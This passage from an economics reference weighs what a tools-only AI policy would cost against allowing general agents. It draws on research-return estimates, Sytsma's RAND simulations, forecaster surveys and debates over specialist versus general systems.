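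In his view, more than half of progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that they depend on skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could have been made much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. It isn't clear that a larger economy would have helped them realise this sooner.

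Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast and fit 50 to 100 years of medical progress into 5 to 10. He means a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs experiments, not a tool for analysing data. In Benjamin Jones's model of research, a tenfold speed-up likewise requires AI to take over much of the work that people now do.

Amodei's evidence, however, supports the need for talent better than the need for autonomy. He offers AlphaFold as proof of principle, while admitting that it is a narrow tool. A system might only need to read widely and answer questions to spot an overlooked use for something like CRISPR. Aguirre's plan would permit such a system, but the strictest tools-only policy would not. No narrow tool could replace the virtual biologist in directing thousands of experiments at once, so that work would require more human biologists.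 Amodei, too, runs a company that sells general agents.

### What a few years' delay would cost

How many years of life would people lose if a good cancer treatment arrived later? The answer depends on these assumptions:

- Cancer kills 600,000 Americans a year, slightly fewer than the figure in Javorsky (2026), *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, and the number stays constant.
- The treatment prevents one in ten of those deaths, and each person it saves lives ten more years in good health.
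- Everyone who needs it gets it from the day of its launch.
- Nothing else would have saved the same people in the meantime.
- A year of life counts the same whenever someone lives it.

Each year of delay then means 60,000 lives and 600,000 life-years are lost. Once the treatment is available, it saves the same number of people every year in either future, so the total loss depends only on the length of the delay.

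Without further help from AI, the treatment would take 13.5 years to go from first idea to launch. With discovery as fast as Insilico's, tools would cut that to 10.5. Suppose general agents saved two more years by opening trials faster, enrolling patients sooner and closing the gaps between phases. Nobody has measured this, but two years is believable. Clinical development averaged 6.4 years for drugs approved between 2005 and 2009 and 9.1 years for projects under way between 2008 and 2012. The two surveys may not be strictly comparable, but a change in human biology can't explain the 2.7-year difference.

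On these assumptions, tools would add 1.8 million life-years compared with today's methods, and agents would add 3 million. A tools-only policy would therefore lose 1.2 million life-years, or 40% of the possible benefit. The loss would be very different under other assumptions.

| What the treatment does for 60,000 people a year | 2 years late | 10 years late | 20 years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds three months of life | 30,000 life-years | 150,000 | 300,000 |
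| Adds ten years of life | 1.2 million | 6 million | 12 million |

The top row describes a typical cancer drug today. The right-hand column is closer to what Amodei has in mind, since a policy that prevented his compressed century would delay some treatments by decades. The assumption of constant deaths matters more over a delay that long. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and if the number of deaths fell at that pace, the 12 million would shrink to about 10 million.

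The loss of 1.2 million life-years averages a little more than a day per person across 340 million Americans, but it would fall on the 120,000 people who died during the two years and on their families.

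## Is AI worth more in research or in ordinary work?

A tools-only policy keeps much of AI's value if that value lies mostly in science, but loses most of it if the value lies mostly in ordinary work, such as answering customers, keeping accounts and running warehouses.

Leaders of the top AI companies tend to put science first. In *AI is transforming science* (2026), Google executives Manyika and Hassabis call speeding up science "a defining goal" for both of them. More than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used AlphaFold's free database, and the two think the benefits of AI in science are still "largely untapped". In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AGI would make scientific progress much faster, an effect he wrote "may surpass everything else". Four months later he called scientific progress "the biggest driver of overall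 progress", in a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *sam altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025).

Neither man concludes that narrow tools are enough. Altman was writing about AGI. Alphabet made Hassabis its chief scientist in August 2026 so that he could concentrate on developing AGI, according to Enikos' *Google* (2026). Someone can believe that AI's benefits are mostly scientific and still want general agents to deliver them.

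### The case for ordinary work

Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes the opposite case, starting from American growth. Output per hour of work has risen by about 1.9% a year since 1988. Government statisticians credit 0.2 points of that to research paid for by private firms. Epoch AI adds 0.2 for public research, using Fieldhouse and Mertens's (2023) estimate that public research accounts for a quarter of growth in total factor productivity. (They have since lowered this to a fifth, which barely changes the result.) Research therefore contributes about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the growth in output per hour. About half of that growth comes from firms giving each worker more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from better management, practice on the job and the spread of known methods.

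The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in physical capital and $1 trillion in private R&D, and it spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Epoch AI reasons that AI will create the most value by taking over ordinary labour, because that is what the economy now spends the most on.

The essay also argues that AI is unlikely to automate science first. Epoch AI judged that only 6 of 14 tasks listed for medical scientists in the O*NET database, including writing articles and applying for grants, need abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those 6, and the other four included handling toxic materials safely, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. According to the essay, AI will already have taken over a large share of ordinary jobs by the time it can do all this.

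The labels are guesses, and some of the other eight tasks don't require physical work. A general agent could plan and direct a study from a computer, which a narrow tool could not. This part of the argument therefore also supports using general agents in the laboratory.

Epoch AI also doubts that AI research could keep speeding itself up for long, because AI researchers would need ever more chips for their experiments. If chips and researchers were only as interchangeable as machines and workers in American factories, the acceleration would stall before AI software became ten times as efficient.

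Epoch AI concedes that a technology able to automate all R&D, and used only for that, would probably add "at least a few percentage points" to yearly economic growth, more than doubling the US rate. But this technology would have to be something like a general agent confined to laboratories, so narrow tools could deliver only part of the gain.

### Where the next AI worker would add most

Epoch AI argues that AI is worth more in ordinary work because the research workforce is small. But while AI workers are scarce, that small size is a reason to use them in research, because a few extra researchers make a large difference to a small workforce.

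According to the essay, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, and 1% more R&D raises it by roughly a fifth as much, or 0.12%. In a country with 2,000 ordinary workers and 100 researchers, all on the same pay, adding 20 AI workers to ordinary jobs would increase the number of ordinary workers by 1% and output by 0.6%. Adding them to research instead would increase the number of researchers by 20% and eventually raise output by about 2.2%.

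The advantage of research shrinks as the research workforce grows. On these figures, the next AI worker would add more in research until the country had about 400 researchers, human and AI, and more in ordinary work after that. This threshold is rough, because the 0.12% covers laboratory equipment as well as researchers, and research takes longer to produce benefits. Epoch AI also mentions a higher figure of 0.3%, which follows from the work of Bloom and colleagues if research explains all TFP growth, and which would raise the threshold to 1,000 researchers. A country with millions of AI workers would quickly pass either threshold, and most of those workers would be worth more in ordinary jobs.

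Firms won't necessarily use the first advanced AI systems for research. Epoch AI notes that most of the benefit from a discovery goes to people other than the firm that paid for it, so AI companies can earn more by automating office work. Their revenue is therefore a poor measure of the benefit lost under a tools-only policy, because it leaves out most of the value of research.

### What a dollar of research returns

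In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2022) estimate how much of that value reaches society as a whole. They imagine a country that stops all research for one year and then resumes the same projects. Every later advance arrives a year late, so if income per person normally grows by 1.8% a year, it is about 1.8% lower in every future year than it would have been. The country saves one year's research spending, which in the United States is about 2.7% of GDP.

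To compare a permanent loss with a one-time saving, economists discount the future. At a discount rate of 5%, losing 1.8% of income for ever is as bad as losing 36% of one year's income now. A dollar of research therefore returns

(0.018 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.027 ≈ 13.3

dollars. This assumes that growth depends entirely on formal research and that the benefits arrive at once. With a 20-year delay, the return falls to $4.90. If the country also has to pay for the new equipment that puts each idea to use, the return without the delay is between $4.00 and $5.30. Jones and Summers settle on about $5 as a conservative estimate, and say that allowing for health benefits or overstated inflation could easily raise it to $10 or even $20.

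The largest disagreement with Epoch AI is over growth that doesn't come directly from a research budget. Epoch AI counts learning on the job as a separate source of growth. Jones and Summers reply that such learning usually follows a new product. For example, aircraft workers became much faster at building planes, but only after engineers had designed the planes and somebody had paid for the factory. Both descriptions are accurate, and how much of the growth to credit to research depends on how much of this learning would have happened without the research.

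Even if research contributes only 0.4 points of growth, the same formula gives a return of about $3 per dollar. Research can be an excellent investment and still account for a small part of growth, because the economy does so little of it. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that based its own estimate on this method, concluded that some efforts to speed up innovation would probably be worth funding, but it remained "relatively skeptical" that faster innovation should be society's main priority.

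These returns are averages for existing research, but AI tools would add more research. If laboratories already fund the best projects, the additional ones will have lower returns. Jones and Summers think the drop may be small because nobody can reliably pick the best projects in advance. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' initial scores for start-ups hardly predicted how the companies later performed.

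### Benefits that American growth figures miss

The official 0.2 points for private research covers only spillovers, the benefits to firms other than the one that paid for the research, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development*. The paying firm's own benefits are counted elsewhere in the accounts, as a return on capital. The Bureau's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts these at 0.1 points a year for 1987 to 2024. Including them would raise the total for public and private research from 0.4 to about 0.5 points.

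New ideas also lead firms to buy more equipment, and growth accountants credit the resulting growth to capital. In the standard model, where capital earns a third of income, 0.4 points of TFP growth eventually produce 0.6 points of income growth.

Research also benefits other countries. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) tracks productivity in 69 other countries after changes in American research funding that had little to do with economic conditions at the time. A funding increase worth 1% of the existing stock of federal research capital raised total factor productivity abroad by about 1% after 12 years. The gain peaked at 1.8% in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and at 0.7% in member countries. De Souza and colleagues estimate that the worldwide return on non-military research is about twice the return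 to the United States alone. A bookkeeping agent's work, by contrast, mainly benefits the firm that uses it.

GDP also leaves out most of the value of a longer life, although health accounts for about 30% of American R&D spending. Jones and Summers cite William Nordhaus's finding that longer lives have been worth more to Americans each year than the measured growth in their consumption. Counting longer life raises the estimated return on each dollar of research from $13.30 to between $15.80 and $31.90, depending on how highly people value health and how fast it improves. Jones and Summers call these figures especially speculative. They credit research with the whole gain in life expectancy, including the part due to clean water and anti-smoking campaigns, reasoning that both relied on scientific discoveries. Faster laboratory work may also add years of life more slowly than past research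 did, because new drugs would still have to go through slow trials.

### From faster research to higher incomes

The following estimate of how much richer better tools would make people is this reference's own calculation, not a published one. It uses the 2.25-fold research speed-up from the earlier example based on Benjamin Jones's model, in which tools perfect a quarter of people's research tasks and half of the machines' tasks.

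If research now contributes 0.4 points of yearly growth, making it 2.25 times as productive raises its contribution to 0.9 points. Growth rises by 0.5 points, and after 20 years income is about 10% higher than it would have been. If research contributes 1 point, growth rises by 1.25 points and income is about 28% higher. The 1-point case assumes that research accounts for roughly all TFP growth, which has averaged 0.9% a year since 1987.

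This simple version leaves out diminishing returns. The last two columns of the table include them, based on the assumption that research effort has to grow by 4% a year to keep growth steady, as in the earlier example of ideas getting harder to find.

| Research's contribution to yearly growth | Basis | Income gain after 20 years, no diminishing returns | After 20 years, with diminishing returns | Eventual gain, with diminishing returns |
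|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | Epoch AI | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| 0.6 points | The same, plus the equipment that new ideas lead firms to buy | 16% | 8% | 13% |
| 1 point | Research explains about all TFP growth | 28% | 14% | 22% |
| 1.8 points | Jones and Summers, before adjustments | 56% | 27% | 44% |

Diminishing returns halve the gain over 20 years and eventually stop it from growing. The delay between research and its benefits also reduces the gain. Jones and Summers give 6.5 years as a middle estimate of the average delay. With that delay and no diminishing returns, the gains of 10% and 28% after 20 years would fall to about 7% and 18%.

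In June 2025, Altman wrote that AI was already making scientists two or three times as productive, by their own account, which is about the speed-up assumed here. American TFP grew by 0.8% that year, slightly less than its long-run average. This is weak evidence against a large effect, because most of the benefits would not have arrived yet. The scientists may also have meant only the parts of their work that AI helps with.

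More research may not bring more growth. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that inventors' share of the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth stayed weak. Using more than four decades of data on American firms, Teresa Fort and colleagues found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as before, and that those ideas help them grow about as much as they used to. These findings contradict the usual explanation for weak productivity growth, which is that ideas are getting harder to find. Something else has slowed all firms alike, perhaps an ageing population or the slower spread of methods from the best firms to the rest.

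EIG concludes that a large increase in ideas from AI might not produce a boom. Even if it doesn't, the extra ideas should leave the economy richer than it would otherwise have been, if ideas still help firms as much as they did. Fort and colleagues' finding is also a reason to expect returns to diminish less sharply than the table assumes.

Automating ordinary work would probably still raise incomes more than faster research would for several decades. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a 50% rise in output from perfecting all cognitive work at σ = 0.5, the bottleneck strength behind the 2.25-fold research speed-up, even if the displaced workers stay idle. Without diminishing returns, faster research would take about 81 years to match that gain if it added 0.5 points to annual growth, and 33 years if it added 1.25 points. With stronger bottlenecks, at σ = 0.3, perfecting cognitive work would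 raise output by only 19%, and the tools would speed up research 1.8-fold. Faster research would then take about 55 years to match the 19% gain if research contributes 0.4 points of growth, or 22 years if it contributes 1 point.

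## What does a direct comparison of the two economies find?

The estimates so far for faster research and for automated office work come from separate models. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) combines both in one model and simulates two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045 that start out identical. In Tool World, AI only ever assists people, while in Agent World, AI agents do any job at least as well as a person and can multiply.

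Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, wanted to quantify a long-running dispute. Tegmark thinks controllable tools can deliver great advances, while Gwern, an independent writer on AI, argues that agents will always outperform tools. Sytsma chose two extremes as limits on what might happen, not as forecasts. The project's donors include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who also fund work on AI risk, though RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

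### How AI enters each world

Output depends on capital, technology and labour. In Tool World,

output = capital^0.35 × (technology × people)^0.65

and in Agent World,

output = capital^0.35 × (technology × (people + ω × agents))^0.65

where ω (omega) is the number of workers one agent can replace. If ω is 3, a firm with 100 employees and 50 agents produces as much as a firm with 250 employees and the same buildings and machines.

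Tools don't appear in the first equation at all. They help only by improving technology, which advances as researchers find new ideas:

growth in technology = λ × research effort ÷ technology^0.55

Here λ (lambda) is the basic productivity of research. Dividing by technology makes ideas harder to find, so each time technology doubles, the same research effort yields about 30% less growth. Sytsma's version is much milder than the earlier example of ideas getting harder to find, in which the same effort yielded 75% less.

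Suppose each world has 100 human researchers. Tools make each of them 10% to 90% more productive, so Tool World's research effort equals that of 110 to 190 researchers without tools. After that, it grows only as fast as the number of human researchers, about 2.4% a year. In Agent World, 50 agents that each did the work of ten scientists would raise research effort from 100 to 600, and more agents could join them the following year.

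The number of agents depends on computing power. Agent World spends part of its output on chips and data centres, and the price of computing falls by 15% a year. Starting in a "take-off" year between 2026 and 2030, cheaper computing also lets each machine run more agents. Sytsma uses this effect to represent agents building and improving other agents.

By 2045 a dollar buys about 26 times as much computing as in 2025. At the strongest setting for self-replication, each unit of computing also runs 26 times as many agents, so a dollar pays for more than 600 times as many agents as in 2025. At the weakest setting, it pays for about 36 times as many.

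Nobody knows the right values for most of this, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with random values from these ranges.

| What varies | Range |
|---|---|
| Extra research per scientist with AI tools | 10% to 90% |
| Ordinary work one agent does, compared with a person | 1 to 10 times |
| Research one agent does, compared with a scientist | 1 to 20 times |
| Share of GDP invested in computing for AI | 0.3% to 10% |
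| Agents that one unit of computing can run | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| Strength of self-replication | 0.1 to 1 |
| Share of GDP saved and invested overall | 20% to 30% |

Sytsma bases the upper limits for agents partly on working hours. An agent that never stops works about four times as many hours as a person, and he allows for it to be faster or better too. He labels most of the agent settings "highly speculative" or "pure speculation", so the share of runs that end a certain way is not the probability of that outcome.

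### Results of the thousand runs

| World | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World and produces about 3.6 times as much by 2045. In most runs it starts to pull away within 10 to 15 years.

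The average of 3.6 is higher than a typical result because output in a few runs ends up thousands of times larger or more. A lead of 3.8 points a year, compounded over 20 years, makes an economy only 2.1 times as large. If 999 runs ended at 1.7 times Tool World's output and one ended at 1,900 times, the average would be 3.6.

The median is a better guide to what usually happens in the model. The median growth gap is 2.6 percentage points a year, and growing at 4.6% instead of 2.0% makes Agent World about 65% richer than Tool World in 2045. That is still a very large loss for a tools-only policy, but it is roughly the gap between a rich country and a less rich one, while a 3.6-fold difference is closer to the gap between a rich country and a middle-income one.

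The gap depends most on how many agents a unit of computing can run, how much the economy invests in computing, and how good agents are at research. Agent World finishes behind in about 2% of runs, typically by 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. Sytsma attributes this to scarce computing and inefficient agents. Another reason may be that, in his equations, human researchers in Agent World get no benefit from tools. A real country with agents would keep its tools, so these runs are only weak support for banning agents.

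Sytsma also sorted the runs by the share of researchers who are agents. Where agents make up less than a quarter, Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World. Where they make up 90% or more, Agent World's lead in yearly growth by 2045 is given as more than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points in different passages of the report. In these economies, productivity growth dips around 2040 as ideas get harder to find, and recovers once there are enough agents to make up for it.

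Sytsma concludes that a country which only partly adopts agents may get few of the benefits. But the sorting doesn't show that a high share of agents in research causes the rapid growth. Cheap computing and efficient agents produce that high share, and they also put many agents in offices and factories. A country that put all its agents in laboratories, a policy Sytsma doesn't simulate, would need only about six agents for every 100 people to make agents 90% of its researchers.

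### Which way the assumptions push

The next table shows how each assumption affects the estimated loss from a tools-only policy.

| Assumption | Effect on the estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Agents replace human labour perfectly | Raises it |
| Every agent is at least as productive as a person | Raises it |
| Tools make research only 1.1 to 1.9 times as productive | Raises it |
| Tools help nobody outside research | Raises it, unless the policy bans such tools |
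| Safety is solved and workers change jobs easily | Raises it |
| Nothing ties the number of agents to the energy supply | Raises it, mainly in the explosive runs |
| Agents need a great deal of computing | Lowers it |
| Future output is discounted at 8% a year | Lowers it |
| The comparison stops in 2045 | Lowers it |
| Only output counts, not health or length of life | Probably lowers it |

Sytsma says his settings already allow for practical limits such as energy. But he doesn't check whether power stations could supply enough electricity for the agents in each run, and in some runs agents outnumber people by thousands to one. An energy shortage would affect those runs most, so it would reduce the average of 3.6 much more than the median.

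The computing assumption works in the other direction and may matter a great deal, because the number of agents per unit of computing affects the results more than any other setting. Sytsma starts from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. A machine running at that rate for a full day does one petaFLOP-day of computing, and a human working day takes about a quarter of that. But his range allows one agent for every 100 to 100,000 petaFLOP-days, so even his most efficient agent needs roughly 400 times as much computing as the brain estimate implies. If agents were as efficient as brains, Agent World would have far more of them.

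### Why tools achieve so little in the model

Tool World ends up only 3% richer than the economy without AI, partly because of how Sytsma fits the model to the present.

He sets λ so that total factor productivity grows by 0.9% in 2025, the recent American rate. He writes that this growth comes from human researchers and "whatever AI assistance is assumed in 2025". Any help that scientists already had from AI is therefore part of the starting point rather than a benefit of Tool World.

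A rough calculation suggests that more than half of the tools' benefit may be missing from Sytsma's result. The middle of his range makes research 1.5 times as productive. If that boost came on top of the 0.9%, his equations would put output in 2045 about 8% above the no-AI path. He reports 3%, which corresponds to a boost of only about 1.2 times. The gap most likely comes from fitting the model to 2025, although he doesn't explain how he applied it to each world.

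The range itself is also low for future tools. Sytsma bases it on studies in which AI raised workers' productivity by 14% to 60% across various jobs, but those studies measured early assistants rather than specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Under Sytsma's equations, the 1.44-fold and 2.25-fold research speed-ups from the earlier examples would raise output by about 7% and 20% by 2045. The larger gain would narrow the median gap between the two worlds from about 65% to about 43%, if Agent World did not change.

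In Tool World, also, only researchers get tools, and they make up about 0.5% of the population. It therefore fairly represents the strictest tools-only policy, but not Tegmark and Aguirre's proposal. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) cites a study in which an AI assistant helped customer-service staff resolve 14% more issues an hour. If assistants achieved the same gain across all cognitive work, output would rise by about 4% at σ = 0.5 even before firms invested more, which is more than Tool World gains in 20 years.

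### If some work still needs people

Agent World's rapid growth depends heavily on the assumption that agents are perfect substitutes for people. The production equation adds agents and people together, so a shortage of electricians never matters as long as there are enough agents. In effect, this assumes that agents can do physical work, which would take robots as well as software.

Suppose instead that agents can do all cognitive work, which accounts for half of all wages, and people must do the rest. The two kinds of work are complements, with σ = 0.5 as in the bottleneck formula. The table compares output under the two assumptions, with today's output set at 1 and technology and other capital held fixed.

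| Agents per human worker | Agents can do everything | Half needs people, who stay in their jobs | Half needs people, and office workers move into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

If people can change jobs, one agent per worker is worth nearly as much when half of the work needs people as when agents can do everything. The difference becomes large when agents greatly outnumber people. Going from 10 to 100 agents per worker quadruples output if agents can do everything, but adds only about 6% if half of the work needs people and office workers can move into it. Research would face a similar limit wherever experiments need people to carry them out.

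Bottlenecks would therefore shrink the average gap much more than the median, because the explosive runs depend on huge numbers of agents. They would also slow the investment that produces more agents, since Agent World pays for its computing out of its output. But a gap would remain, because even in the last column output more than doubles, far beyond anything in Tool World.

Sytsma acknowledges that growth in Agent World would probably be much lower if human and AI labour are complements, and notes that studies of current AI mostly find that they are. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a later report on competition between countries, again assumes perfect substitution but relaxes the assumption in an appendix. There, each extra agent adds less to the effective workforce while people still matter in production. This effect fades once agents dominate, but only if σ is above 1. If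 σ is below 1, the same formula shows the effect getting stronger as agents multiply. Sytsma hasn't rerun the comparison of tools and agents with the assumption relaxed.

### What the lost output is worth

Sytsma asks how large Tool World's other advantages, such as safety and stability, would have to be to make up for its lower output. For each run, he adds up the yearly output until 2045, discounted at 8%. He then calculates each world's *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed amount that a planner would value as highly as a gamble over its runs.

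The answer depends on risk aversion (γ), which measures how fast extra income loses value as people get richer. Someone with an even chance of getting $100,000 or $400,000 would swap it for a certain $225,000 if their γ were 0.5, $200,000 if it were 1, and about $108,000 if it were 10, because at that level they care almost entirely about the worse result.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Benefits Tool World would need, in multiples of 2025 GDP | The same, as a share of Tool World's output |
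|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 23% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 21% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 18% |
| 5 | 1.7 | 14% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 10% |

The two columns are consistent because Tool World's discounted output over the period is about 12 times 2025 GDP. A very cautious planner should therefore choose Tool World if its safety and other benefits are worth at least 1.2 times 2025 GDP. Sytsma puts this at about $32 trillion for the United States, or roughly $94,000 per person. He considers that a low threshold when the alternative may include human extinction.

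Every run assumes safe agents, so the calculation leaves out the risk of catastrophe. The planner is uncertain only about how much richer the agents will make people. A higher γ lowers the bar because it gives little weight to the runs with explosive growth.

The 8% discount rate also keeps the threshold low. At that rate, a dollar of output in 2045 is worth only 21 cents today, compared with 38 cents at 5% and 55 cents at 3%. Most of the agents' advantage comes late in the period, so a lower rate would raise the threshold considerably.

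A longer horizon would also raise the threshold. In a footnote, Sytsma lets the gap in growth continue forever after 2045, and the threshold rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP. His formula gives a finite answer only when growth stays below the discount rate, so he must have left out or capped the runs in which Agent World grows by more than 8% a year. Those are the runs where a permanent ban would cost the most.

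These thresholds include health only to the extent that it shows up in GDP, so people who expect agents to speed up medicine should want a higher threshold than Sytsma's.

### The price of a year's delay

Many advocates of tools want to postpone agents until they are safe rather than ban them permanently. Sytsma estimates the value of an earlier start by bringing each Agent World run forward by one year from its take-off. With an 8% discount rate, the median value is about 0.6 of a year's GDP, though 5% of runs give about 0.2 or less and another 5% give 3.8 or more. The median is 0.7 with a 5% discount rate and 0.4 with a 12% rate.

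These figures include some growth that has nothing to do with agents, because Sytsma counts the whole increase in output over the previous year for every year after take-off. An economy without agents that grew steadily at 2% would score about 0.2 on the same measure, so agents probably add closer to 0.4 of a year's GDP at the median.

Sytsma converts his 0.6 to 5% of GDP for each month of delay, or about $1.4 trillion in the United States. At that rate, he finds, about 24 months of delay would add up to 1.2 times GDP, the lowest threshold for choosing Tool World. Without ordinary growth, the same calculation gives about three years. Neither figure is a sound limit on how long safety work should take, because both combine a very cautious planner's threshold with a monthly value from the median run. A less cautious planner, with a threshold of 2.5, could accept a delay about twice as long.

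### Comparisons from 2026

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the RAND results with bottlenecks included. Its publisher, the Anthropic Institute, is part of a company that sells general agents. The five economists, who include Charles Jones, set σ at 0.5 and model AI that does cognitive but not physical work. In their modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, American GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% and 32% higher than it would be without AI.

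In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year. Bottlenecks therefore limit how long very fast growth can last, but don't rule it out while AI is spreading into new work. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, perfecting all cognitive work at σ = 0.5 can multiply output by at most 2.25, even if displaced workers find other jobs. At 15% a year, the economy would reach that limit about four years after 2030 unless machines had started to do physical work too. Nearly one in five cognitive workers would also be unemployed during the boom, a harm that Sytsma's model leaves out.

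Korinek and colleagues separate AI's effect on research from its effect on other work, though they don't compare tools with agents. In all three of their scenarios, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because physical tasks slow the research. They call this a lower bound because they leave out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other. The estimate is still consistent with Tool World, where the gain is also below 1% by 2030. Almost all of the 32% comes from AI doing ordinary cognitive work, which a strict tools-only policy would forbid.

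Forecasters expect a smaller gap than Sytsma's. Between October 2025 and February 2026, a survey asked 69 economists and several other groups about three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, which resembles Tool World, AI is "a capable assisting technology for humans" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). In the rapid one, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

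Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the median economist's growth forecast for 2050 was 2% a year with slow AI progress and 3.5% with rapid progress. AI experts expected 5.3% with rapid progress, close to Agent World's average. The economists' gap of 1.5 points would make the faster economy about 34% richer after 20 years, roughly half the lead in Sytsma's median run. But in the economists' slow scenario, AI turns out to be less capable rather than being restricted by a ban, and their rapid-progress forecasts may allow for regulation, unemployment and other obstacles that Sytsma assumes away.

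## Would narrow tools be as good at science as general systems?

The comparisons so far assume that a narrow tool is excellent at its own job, which may be too generous. If a system has to know many fields to be very good at one, a tools-only policy would reduce scientific ability even in the fields it permits. If learning many fields instead makes a system worse at each one, the policy would sacrifice less benefit than the earlier estimates suggest.

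As of 2026, the answer seems to depend on the field. In mathematics, general systems are now far better than the specialised tools of two years ago, but specialised tools still seem to be better at predicting how molecules behave.

### The case for specialists

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argues that the field should stop aiming for generality. It argues, for example, that a system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry is unlikely to predict the structures as well as a specialist. The paper starts from the "no free lunch" theorem of 1997, which shows that no single method of learning or search works best on every possible problem. It adds that a system with limited computing power has less for each task when it takes on more tasks. Tasks can also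 interfere with each other in training, when an adjustment that improves performance on one worsens performance on another (known as negative transfer).

The theorem is weaker support than it looks, because it covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern. Real sciences have a lot in common. Chemists and biologists both need statistics, programming and the ability to read a paper, so learning biology may well make a system better at chemistry.

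The argument about limited computing power depends on the size of the training budgets. If a specialist costs $10 million to train, and a general system costs $10 billion with 0.1% of that spent on proteins, then both get $10 million of training on proteins. The general system will be better if the rest of its training helps with proteins, and worse if it interferes.

The paper's main example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, a task where general knowledge probably helps little. Its designers trained it on more than 100,000 structures already measured by experiment and built it around the geometry of molecules. Chess is similar. As Goldfeder and colleagues point out, programmers can easily write software that plays far better than Magnus Carlsen, and that software needs to know only chess.

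Their proposal is not a tools-only policy, however. They suggest aiming for a system that can quickly learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks people can't. A rule against generality would forbid such a system even if everything it learned to do was specialised. They also accept that a general system might match a specialist if it developed specialised parts. Some large models already work this way, sending different queries to different parts of the network.

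### General ability from many small services

The engineer Eric Drexler wants general ability to come from a large collection of separate AI services, a future he describes in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers a bounded result for some task, such as translating a document, using bounded resources in bounded time. Some services would develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover almost every task without any single system pursuing open-ended goals.

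Few of the small, irregular jobs in a laboratory justify building a separate tool, but many more would if AI could build one in a few minutes. Someone or something would still have to notice the job and connect the tools. Drexler includes a service that coordinates the others and gives the user a single interface, which would look to the user much like an obedient general agent.

Drexler's collection of services can therefore do whatever an agent can, though this is partly true by definition. He writes that anyone who thinks an agent could offer more has either misunderstood the model or rejected it. A strict tools-only policy would ban the coordinator, and probably also the services that build new services. Scientists would keep the individual tools and do the coordinating themselves. Regulators would also find it hard to say which combinations to ban, since Drexler sees "no bright line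 between agents and non-agents".

He also distinguishes between what a system knows and what it does. For example, broad knowledge of the world can improve a service that only translates. A rule that limits what a system may be used for would therefore reduce its scientific ability less than one that limits what it may learn.

### Why Gwern expects agents to win

Gwern, an independent writer whose view RAND contrasted with Tegmark's, thinks agents will outperform tools at thinking as well as acting. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he argues that an agent learns better because it can choose its own data, decide how long to compute and try things out.

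Researchers might want to find the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which an enzyme stops working, to within a tenth of a degree. Testing every tenth of a degree would take about 1,000 tests, but starting at 50 degrees and halving the remaining range after each result would take ten. Gwern cites theoretical results with the same pattern. In these results, if ε is the allowed error, the number of examples a system needs grows with 1/ε when it can't choose them, but only with log(1/ε) when it can.

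His best-known example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict moves from records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that did not appear in those records.

Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, since an agent can always choose not to act. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps. He concedes that agents are harder to build and can take much more computing power to train.

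Most of the evidence in Gwern's essay concerns choices within a narrow job. AlphaGo chose moves on a Go board and could do nothing else. Other systems in the essay choose their own training examples or settings, which affects nothing outside the developer's computers. A tools-only policy could allow all of these choices, and a biologist can halve a temperature range without any AI. The essay makes a good case against tools that learn only from a fixed set of data, but its case for systems that can do every kind of work is much weaker.

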